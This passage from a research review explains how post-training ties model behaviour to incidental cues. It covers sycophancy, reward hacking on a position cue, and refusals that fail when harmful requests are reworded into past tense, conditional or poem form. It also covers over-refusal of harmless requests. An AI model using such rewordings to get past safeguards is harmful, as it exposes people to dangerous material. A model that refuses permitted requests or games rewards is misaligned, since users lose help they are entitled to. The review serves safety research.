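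Larger models learned these patterns as well. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same supervised data. Murray and colleagues measured three patterns and found significant effects in all three versions. The smallest version was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend by size.

Earlier turns in a conversation had a larger effect. When Murray and colleagues put a few exchanges before an invention question, false denials became less common, even when those exchanges were rebuttals. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate denial with short, standalone questions because the training examples had that form. If so, the cue includes the lack of earlier conversation, which few people would think to vary in a test.

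Most of these patterns affect a model's manner or accuracy, and only the rebuttals and the iPhone refusals come close to being values. The retraining experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning.

### The goblin habit

Rewards can produce accidental patterns too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often, mostly in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The increase was even larger by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful and wise. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

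OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. An equal relative rise still leaves a wide gap between the two, so most goblin mentions could appear under the Nerdy personality even as the habit spread beyond it.

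OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as supervised examples for later training, so a rewarded verbal tic can enter the next model's data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, as a stopgap, never to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

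Talking about goblins is a verbal tic rather than a value, since it doesn't affect what the model refuses, approves or aims at. But it shows that a reward given under one personality can change how the model writes outside that personality, and the same could happen to a value. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the goblin talk spread directly through reinforcement learning and how much through recycled answers.

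Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They used supervised examples to train two small models in four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user about a proposed solution, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 different system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other prompts, while those trained under some of the more unusual prompts mentioned goblins mostly under their training prompt.

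Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour trained under it stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all of a model's personas share a default persona, and that training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared part. Their results are better evidence than OpenAI's that values can spread in this way, because flattery and cheating are closer to values than mentioning goblins is.

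### What reinforcement learning does to these patterns

The later stages of post-training do not necessarily remove what supervised fine-tuning accidentally taught. Murray and colleagues measured three of Tülu 3's patterns after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. They found that the patterns sometimes grew and sometimes shrank but in general did not disappear, and they could find no simple way to predict the changes. The invented sympy results persisted even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics.

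Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found much the same for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They ran three tests on three open models at each stage of training. In all nine combinations, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In Tülu 3, it raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but lowered how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from 50.9% to 45.1%. Sycophancy is a value, but these tests did not link it to any stylistic cue.

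A result from evolutionary biology helps to explain why the direction varies. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, score each possible answer by how much of some trait it shows, s. They write ω for the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

```
change in trait = Cov(ω, s)
```

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. The reward need not mention flattery at all, so long as flattering answers happen to score better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies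 Sycophancy*, derive a similar condition for rewards learned from human preferences.

The equation also implies that reinforcement learning can't amplify a trait that never appears in the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the first instances. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model traits such as overconfidence and a fondness for goblins by altering only 5% of the examples. They altered both the supervised data and the preference pairs, because preference training does little to strengthen a trait the model almost never shows. They also compared the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, and found that training on it made a model easier to talk out of its refusals than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

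Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a very small model with half a billion weights, which answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or 10% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it can only account for a change after the fact. Following the hints also helped a model that was bad at arithmetic get more answers right, so the trait contributed to the reward as well as accompanying it.

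Reinforcement learning can make a model depend on an incidental cue even when every reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the right answer was always option A. On questions with shuffled answers, Llama 3.1 8B then chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. Real training data would also rarely contain such a consistent pattern.

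Mishra and colleagues then gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Without the biased training, the model almost never picked it in either position. The test used a single question sampled 50 times, but in it a position cue learned in arithmetic, rather than a preference for harm, determined a moral choice. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers only partly undid the habit. In two of three training runs, the model still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

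## Refusals that depend on grammar

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of 100 harmful requests when they asked directly, but 88% when they had 20 attempts to reword each request as a question about the past. Their rewording changed the tense and also turned commands into questions, so the result didn't show which change mattered. Klerings and colleagues separated the two in *Mood Matters*. Turning commands into present-tense questions made models answer more harmful requests, and moving the questions into the past had a further effect. Models answered even more harmful requests when the phrasing was conditional.

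### One request in eight forms

Klerings and colleagues started with a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all written as commands. A Llama model rewrote each one in seven other forms: a question in the present, past or future tense, a passive question, an indirect statement, a hypothetical conditional, and an abstract phrase built around a noun. In the noun form, "explain how yeast makes bread rise" might become "an explanation of the role of yeast in the rising of bread". The researchers checked the grammar of samples of each form by hand. They then tested every harmful request ten times in each form on 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They counted an attempt as successful only if the judge model, WildGuard, classified the answer as both complying with the request and containing harmful material.

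All 16 models did worst on the conditional form, where the attack success rate was between 15 percentage points (Tülu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model) higher than for commands. Picking the worst of seven forms would produce some gap by chance, but then the worst form would vary from model to model. The larger model had the wider gap in three of the eight families, so size did not reliably protect against the problem.

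Counting a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeds magnifies small differences. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model the team used to study the mechanism, the gap was 60 points over ten tries but 24 points when the model gave a single answer, always choosing its most probable next token. The table shows that model's single-answer results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each form.

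| Form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Indirect statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

The model refused indirect statements almost as reliably as commands, so the split is not simply between commands and other forms. It also refused harmless requests most often when they were phrased in one of these two ways. Both forms seem to make the model more likely to refuse in general. If they only helped it detect harm, it should have refused fewer of the harmless requests.

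### Recognising harm without refusing

Changing a request's grammar can get a model to answer it, but doesn't seem to keep the model from representing it as harmful. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe on commands, which classified each request by whether the model's activations were closer to the average for harmful commands or for harmless ones. The probe was about 70% accurate in every grammatical form, even where the attack success rate rose steeply.

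*Mood Matters* concludes that models still recognize harm, so some other signal must cause the failures. The probe's modest accuracy is weak support for that conclusion, and the probe might also respond to vocabulary, since most words stay the same when the grammar changes. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers that only count words and short phrases did nearly as well as probes on familiar data, and that probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words. The closely matched requests in *Mood Matters* reduce the risk that its probe is responding to vocabulary.

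Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer better evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They read a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, a few formatting tokens later. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests at the first point, but resembled answered harmless requests at the second. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, according to the team's conference slides.

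Adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as help with making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which the team interprets as the model still judging the request harmless.

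It is unclear what the "No" reply shows. In their slides, Zhao and colleagues show that adding the refusal direction also produces "No" when the request is for help with making a bomb, where the correct reply is "Certainly". The direction may simply favour words of refusal, whatever the model represents about harm. Zhao and colleagues accepted this possibility in a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong. The switch to "Certainly" is more convincing, because a push towards words of refusal can't explain it.

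The harmfulness direction can also help detect harmful requests. A detector based on Qwen2's own representation of harm caught 75% of one set of harmful requests that had been reworded to be persuasive, all of which had got past Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented their harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on LessWrong, adds that directions taken from late in pretraining could already steer the finished Olmo assistant, though only modestly. Directions taken after post-training had begun steered it much more effectively.

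The separation is not complete. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it in five model families, but only at certain depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were close together in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in late ones. Some attacks that rewrite the request weakened the harm signal, so a model can fail to refuse because it has failed to recognise harm. The signal often returned while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it. Those attacks were more elaborate than a change of grammar, and the 70% probe is still the main evidence for the effect of grammar alone.

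### Strengthening a feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search the activations of Gemma 2 2B for what besides harm drives refusal. They looked for latents that would raise the refusal signal if strengthened and that were more active in commands than in conditional sentences. They then hand-picked those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. The most effective had a label about imperative verbs and commands.

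Strengthening this latent without changing the requests' wording made the model refuse all 97 harmful requests it had answered in the seven other forms. Three randomly chosen latents, strengthened by the same amount, caused refusals in 18% of cases on average, so simply disturbing the model accounts for some refusals. Strengthening the command latent also turned 49% to 66% of answers to harmless requests into refusals, depending on the form.

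Klerings and colleagues infer that the command signal and the harm signal add up. A harmful request already has a strong harm signal, so adding the command latent's signal reliably causes a refusal. The harmless requests in this test sound suspicious, so they start somewhat closer to a refusal than everyday requests, which seem to have almost no harm signal. Three larger models refused 10% to 35% of the suspicious-sounding harmless commands on average, but at most 1% of 60 everyday commands.

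Weakening the latent had a much smaller effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands. With the latent weakened, it gave a harmless answer in up to 23% of cases and a harmful one in only 8%. Most refusals therefore persist because of something other than the command signal. This makes it hard to accept the team's description of syntax as "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal", especially as the same model refused 98% of harmful requests phrased as statements.

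The random latents are also a weak control. The team chose the command latent partly because it would raise the refusal signal, then set its strength so that it did, so a high success rate was likely. A stronger control would use latents that raise the refusal signal equally but are unrelated to grammar.

It is also uncertain what the latent represents. Michael A. (2026) argues in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that the usual way of labelling a latent, from the texts that activate it most and a test at one typical strength, can miss results that would change the label. Klerings and colleagues treat the labels as rough guides. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found latents with similar effects, which turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals, respectively. Those latents have labels about "instructions" and getting guidance, so they might respond to a wish for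 usable instructions rather than to the grammar of a command. If so, it would be partly reasonable for refusals to depend on them, because whether someone wants usable instructions is relevant to whether a model should refuse.

### What the training data contributes

Klerings and colleagues trace this dependence on grammar to post-training data, in which most prompts are commands. Commands made up 87%, 81% and 84% of English prompts in the three stages of Olmo 3's post-training, and 73%, 82% and 60% in Tülu 3's. They made up 59% and 81% in the two stages of Apertus's.

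This imbalance can't explain the gap by itself. Most of these commands are harmless and come with helpful answers, so they teach a model to obey commands. The form of the requests that come with refusals should matter more, and in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 the safety examples were more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest of the data. The team suggests that the rest of the data outweighed the safety examples. Another possibility is that conditional and noun-based requests were rare even among the safety examples, which the count would have missed because it covered only commands and questions.

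Retraining gives more direct evidence. The team fine-tuned three copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on a tenth of Tülu 3's supervised examples. The first copy's data contained no safety examples. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the other two, all written as commands for one and in a mixture of grammatical forms for the other. The table gives the attack success rate over ten tries.

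| Form of test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

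Varying the grammar lowered the rate for the conditional to 8% but raised the rate for plain commands from 0% to 23%, the highest of the eight. The team thinks this probably happened because the varied set contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training data still trained the model to obey them. A larger training set might weaken this effect, they think. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following changed little.

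Safety examples don't fully explain the gap, because the model trained without them already answered 90% of harmful conditional requests but only 38% of harmful commands. Pretraining or the other fine-tuning examples must have produced that 52-point difference. Safety examples written as commands widened it to 85 points, because they ended harmful answers to commands but hardly affected answers to conditional requests. Varied safety examples removed most of the original difference.

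Klerings and colleagues don't report over-refusal for these three models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. When such refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate for past-tense requests fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attacks stopped working, but the model refused 22% of harmless borderline requests.

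A defence that doesn't target grammar may help less. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to return to a refusal even after beginning a harmful answer. The gap between commands and the worst grammatical form was 19 points in this version and 25 in the ordinary one.

### Does the rewording change only the grammar?

The instructions for rewriting the requests specified a "hypothetical" conditional and an "abstract" noun form, either of which can make a user sound curious rather than ready to act. The researchers checked that the rewrites were grammatical, but they don't report asking people whether both versions of a request deserved the same response. Refusal can depend heavily on what a request asks for. When Jordan (2026) recast 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for explanations in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal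 Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the refusal disappeared in 263 cases.

Tense may also affect apparent intent. With 20 attempts per request, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 53% of requests reworded in the past tense but only 5% of those reworded in the future tense. Both rewordings produced questions, so the change from command to question can't explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more benign, or that the training data may contain more refusals of requests about the future. These results don't show whether the cause is the meaning of the requests or an accident of the training data.

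If the change in grammar also changed a request's apparent intent, that would only partly justify the models' answers, because an answer counted only if it contained harmful material. WildGuard's labels may also depend on grammar. The human check of those labels covered only about 15 answers per form, too few to show whether WildGuard labels some forms more leniently.

*Mood Matters* covers only English requests and open models, most of them small by current standards. Results for other models are mixed. Shaib and colleagues used learned associations between sentence patterns and subject areas to get past refusals in a version of GPT-4o and in OLMo 2 7B. But *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that six of eight models answered unsafe requests slightly less often (by 2% to 13%) when the requests were phrased as questions instead of commands. Refusals are therefore not always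 less reliable for questions, although this result doesn't show how conditionals would affect them.

GPT-5.5, a much newer commercial model, also showed some sensitivity to wording. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested it with 20 kinds of rewording. Slang raised the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled the most, from 17.0% to 26.1%. That 9-point rise is smaller than any of the 16 gaps in *Mood Matters*, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and scoring.

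## Refusals that depend on format and word choice

A model's refusals can depend on the format a user asks for and on individual words, as well as on grammar. A model may answer a harmful request because it looks like an ordinary task, such as making a list, or refuse a harmless one because it looks dangerous. Both errors may come from the post-training data. If it pairs lists almost entirely with helpful answers, and words like "kill" mostly with refusals, a model can learn to respond to the format or the word instead of the harm.

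### Harmful requests in an everyday format

The request "Create a list of healthy snacks" has a subject, "healthy snacks", and a phrase that sets the format of the answer, "create a list of". Many harmful requests in standard safety tests have the same two parts. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format phrase makes models more likely to answer. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one down to a core phrase, using only words from the original. They then sent both versions to 36 models. They use "ASR inflation" to mean the rise in attack success rate (ASR) when the format phrase is present.

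With the phrase, 32 of the 36 models answered more of the harmful requests. Mistral's models increased the most, while the Gemma and Llama families showed little increase or even a decrease. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference. Two other judge models produced similar results.

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as a model processes text. For each request, they subtracted the average weight on the core phrase from the average weight on the format phrase. Models that gave relatively more weight to the format phrase tended to show more inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 35 models. The correlation is moderate, and because models from the same family resemble each other, these 35 provide less evidence than 35 independent models would. Researchers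 also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

A second clue came from the OLMo models, whose fine-tuning data is public. The format phrases that led these models to answer harmful requests contained word pairs that were more frequent in that data than the pairs in phrases that didn't. We would expect this if the models had learned to associate familiar phrases with helping. But phrases that are common in fine-tuning data are often common in pretraining data too, so the comparison doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

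### Does removing the format remove the request?

One objection is that a bare phrase like "healthy snacks" doesn't specify what the user wants. If the phrase names a dangerous subject instead, the model may reply with a general description that no judge would count as harmful. Adding "create a list of" would then raise the attack success rate simply because it turns the phrase into a request.

Many of the core phrases still ask for something, but the shortening can change more than the format. It turns some questions into commands, just as "How can I sharpen a knife?" would become "Sharpen a knife". Klerings and colleagues found that models refuse commands more reliably than questions, so the change in grammar could account for part of the inflation. Some shortened requests also lost details, such as conditions on the materials to use. Xiao and colleagues checked the shortened versions by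 hand in 100 cases and also used a model that tests whether one text implies another. That test can miss lost details, because a detailed request still implies a vaguer one.

In a more controlled comparison, they added the same format phrases to each of 50 hand-picked harmful aims. Asking for a list raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points on average across the 36 models, which supports the objection. Literary styles had larger effects, about 10 points for poems and 29 for Shakespearean English, though changing the genre can also change what the user is asking for.

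### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training can create a dependence on format. They wrote each of 1,000 harmless instructions in several versions, including one with no format phrase, one that asked for a list and one that asked for a poem. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that touched on safety. They fine-tuned copies of the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on the different versions and tested every copy on harmful requests in each style.

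All the copies became less safe, which often happens when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data. But the attack success rate rose most when the test requests had the same style as the training data. For example, training on lists made the model much more likely to write harmful lists, and training on poems had the same effect on harmful poems. The effect shrank when plain versions replaced some of the styled instructions. The objection about missing requests is weak here because the copies differed only in their training and received identical test requests.

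The cue seems to be that the user wants a list, rather than the exact phrase from training. Harmful list requests still produced a significant increase after they were reworded to remove that phrase, while requests that shared only the opening "Create" had a much smaller effect. This is still entanglement, because wanting a list has no bearing on whether its contents are harmful.

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, which adds a few safety examples in the same style as the fine-tuning data. In their tests, they added 50 such examples to 10,000 harmless ones. When they fine-tuned Llama on poems without any safety examples, its attack success rate for harmful poem requests rose by 39.4 points. With safety examples in their original wording, it rose by 16.6 points, and with SafeStyle it fell by 1.5. For lists, matching the style made little difference, as the rate fell by 3.2 points with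 the original wording and by 3.6 with SafeStyle.

The advantage was also small on Dolly, a public fine-tuning collection with many styles. Without safety examples, Llama's attack success rate rose by 41.6 points. It fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Matching the style is therefore most useful when one unusual style dominates the fine-tuning data. SafeStyle largely preserved the quality of answers to ordinary requests, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. The added refusals may also have made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests in the same style.

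### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A sentence pattern can also become a cue if it appears mostly in one subject area. Shaib and colleagues created this situation with artificial statements of fact, and their 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model did much worse when a fact appeared in another subject's pattern. Larger models were no more robust. The same change lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.42 in the 1-billion-weight version and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the 13-billion-weight version.

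The pattern produced the right answer only if the sentence was also fairly fluent. When the researchers filled the pattern with random words of the right grammatical type, all three models scored below 0.3, even in the usual subject area.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in existing models. On a tweet sentiment task in which they had replaced some words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with familiar sentence patterns and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered the same item correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. We would therefore expect lower scores with the unfamiliar patterns, whatever the reason for the earlier errors. The researchers also caution that they can't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on this data.

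To test how this affects refusals, they gave the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 assistant 1,000 harmful requests, each with a sentence added before or after it. The sentence came either from a set of reasoning exercises that contains no refusals or from mathematics exercises. Without an added sentence, the model refused 40% of the requests. The table shows how often it refused with each version of the sentence.

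| Version of the added sentence | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words, same pattern | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Same meaning, different pattern | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

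The sentence pattern can't explain most of the drop from 40% to 2.5%. Synonyms keep both the pattern and the meaning, yet the model still refused 35.7% of the requests with synonyms. The exact words seem to have mattered much more. The mathematics sentences raised the refusal rate in eight of ten cases, so adding text from an unrelated kind of exercise doesn't reliably weaken refusals.

The added sentences were themselves instructions, so a model may have followed one of them and produced something harmless, which would count as a failure to refuse. Shaib and colleagues show some harmful answers, but the rates in the table measure only whether the model refused.

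### Rewording can cause both errors

When requests are reworded, the same model can both answer harmful ones and refuse harmless ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested five commercial and open models on 370 harmful requests and on XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each request appeared in its original form, as a paraphrase, as an indirect question and in two versions that used Chinese.

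None of these forms was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, only six showed a significant difference, and in most of those the model was safer with the new wording. Responses to individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the harmful requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Between 6% and 18% of the harmless requests went from answered to refused.

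Zhou and colleagues repeated the original harmful requests five times in two of the models and found no new unsafe answers, so random variation probably doesn't explain the first figure. They didn't run this check on the harmless requests. A judge model classified 82% to 94% of the rewordings, depending on the form, as preserving the user's intent, and leaving out the rest barely changed the results.

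These results look more like erratic sensitivity to wording than a general preference for one style. Entanglement could still contribute if a cue affects refusals only on certain subjects. Finding such cases requires checking which harmless features accompany refusals in the training data.

### Refusal triggers

Researchers noticed early on that safety training made models refuse harmless requests. XSTest attributes this to "lexical overfitting", in which models respond to certain words rather than their meaning. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) recounts that a later test set, OR-Bench, showed that safety and over-refusal were strongly linked across models.

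In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of these refusals in the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For instance, a request used to teach a model to refuse to help with a fake customer testimonial may also teach it to associate refusal with making a video and with the words "Can you help me". The researchers call these harmless features refusal triggers.

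To extract them, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, changing only what made it harmful. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. A request about stealing office documents, for instance, became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. They then fine-tuned models on refusals of the original harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, using this loss:

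```
loss = α · (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on helpful answers)
```

A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before this training. After training with α set to 0.2, it refused 71.4%. After training with α set to 1, which gave the helpful answers no influence, it refused all of them, but it may simply have learned to refuse everything.

Xue and colleagues also made the rewrites progressively less similar to the training requests. With α at 0.2, the refusal rate was 70.6% when only the wording changed, 64.3% when the rewrite could leave out one person, object or action, and 45.4% when it could leave out any number of them. Changing only the wording made almost no difference, so the triggers in this experiment seem to be mainly the subject and the actions described.

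To fix this, they train the model to answer the harmless rewrites. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Outcome | Before safety training | With general instructions | With harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused general user requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
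| Refused database questions | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused harmless requests from OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered harmful requests from SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The rewrites were clearly better than the general instructions at preventing over-refusal, but somewhat worse for safety. However, the comparison model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which makes it a weak baseline, and a developer with better training settings might see less benefit. Every refusal rate in the table remained above the level before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below it. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is less reliable than using a model judge.

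Replacing the rewrites with less similar versions raised refusals of general user requests from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, and lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 8.0% to about 4%. This suggests that harmless examples prevent over-refusal best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. However, that resemblance may also make harmful requests harder to refuse, because the two sets teach opposite responses to very similar requests.

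### Stock refusal openings

The form of the refusals in the training data also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divide a typical refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the responses in the safety examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct test set and the harmless ones from XSTest. A reply that only partly helped counted as a refusal.

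| Response to harmful training requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement only | 2% | 52% |
| Stock statement, then reasons | 2% | 61% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 4% | 40% |
| Varied refusal statements, then reasons | 2% | 45% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 4% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 29% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 5% | 20% |

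Removing the stock statement cut over-refusal from 61% to 29%. Surprisingly, "Thank you for asking!" raised over-refusal almost as much as an apology did, although it contains no hint of refusal. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal, whatever its wording.

A model writes its reply one token at a time, so if every safety response starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce them whenever it sees a suspicious word, before it has written anything about the request. The rest of the refusal tends to follow from that opening. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that when the researchers started the reply with an apology, an Olmo 3 base model refused both harmful and harmless requests, including one about stopping a Python program. Safety responses that consist only of reasons have to start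 with something specific to the request, so the model may need to use more of the request's meaning.

Kim and Kim examined which parts of a harmless request most influenced the start of the reply, classifying 79 XSTest requests by hand. After training with stock statements, the most influential parts were risky-sounding words in 61% of the requests. After training on reasons alone, the most influential parts were meaningful parts of the request in 99%.

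They also tried to attach refusals to particular words. For each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", they trained a model whose safety responses included the stock statement only if the request contained that word. Each model answered 6 to 24 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests containing its word than the model trained only on reasons did. Each test used only 50 requests, so 6 points is a difference of three answers. The 24-point drop was for "money", but models trained on the other four words also answered 18 points fewer of the "money" requests, so most of that drop was not specific to the word. The results for "drug", "steal" and "shoot" are better evidence that a single word can become a cue.

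Training on reasons alone made the models slightly more likely to answer direct harmful requests. The trained Llama answered 6% of them instead of 2%, and a Mistral model answered 6% instead of none. On four sets of more elaborate attacks, both models were about as safe as they had been with stock statements. Leaving out the stock statements also helped without any fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim put a few sample responses in the prompt. Llama refused 48% of the harmless requests when the samples included both stock statements and reasons, and 19% when they included only reasons. A developer who still wants a model to state plainly that it is refusing could put that statement after the reasons, although this gives up some of the improvement.

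Stock refusals can also affect the models that score safety tests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data for WildGuard, the judge that Klerings and colleagues used, and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". A judge trained on this data could learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, and might then miss harmful material that follows an apology.

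### Over-refusal in recent commercial models

Over-refusal is much rarer in the strongest recent models than in these experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy. But the trade-off persists in some areas. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

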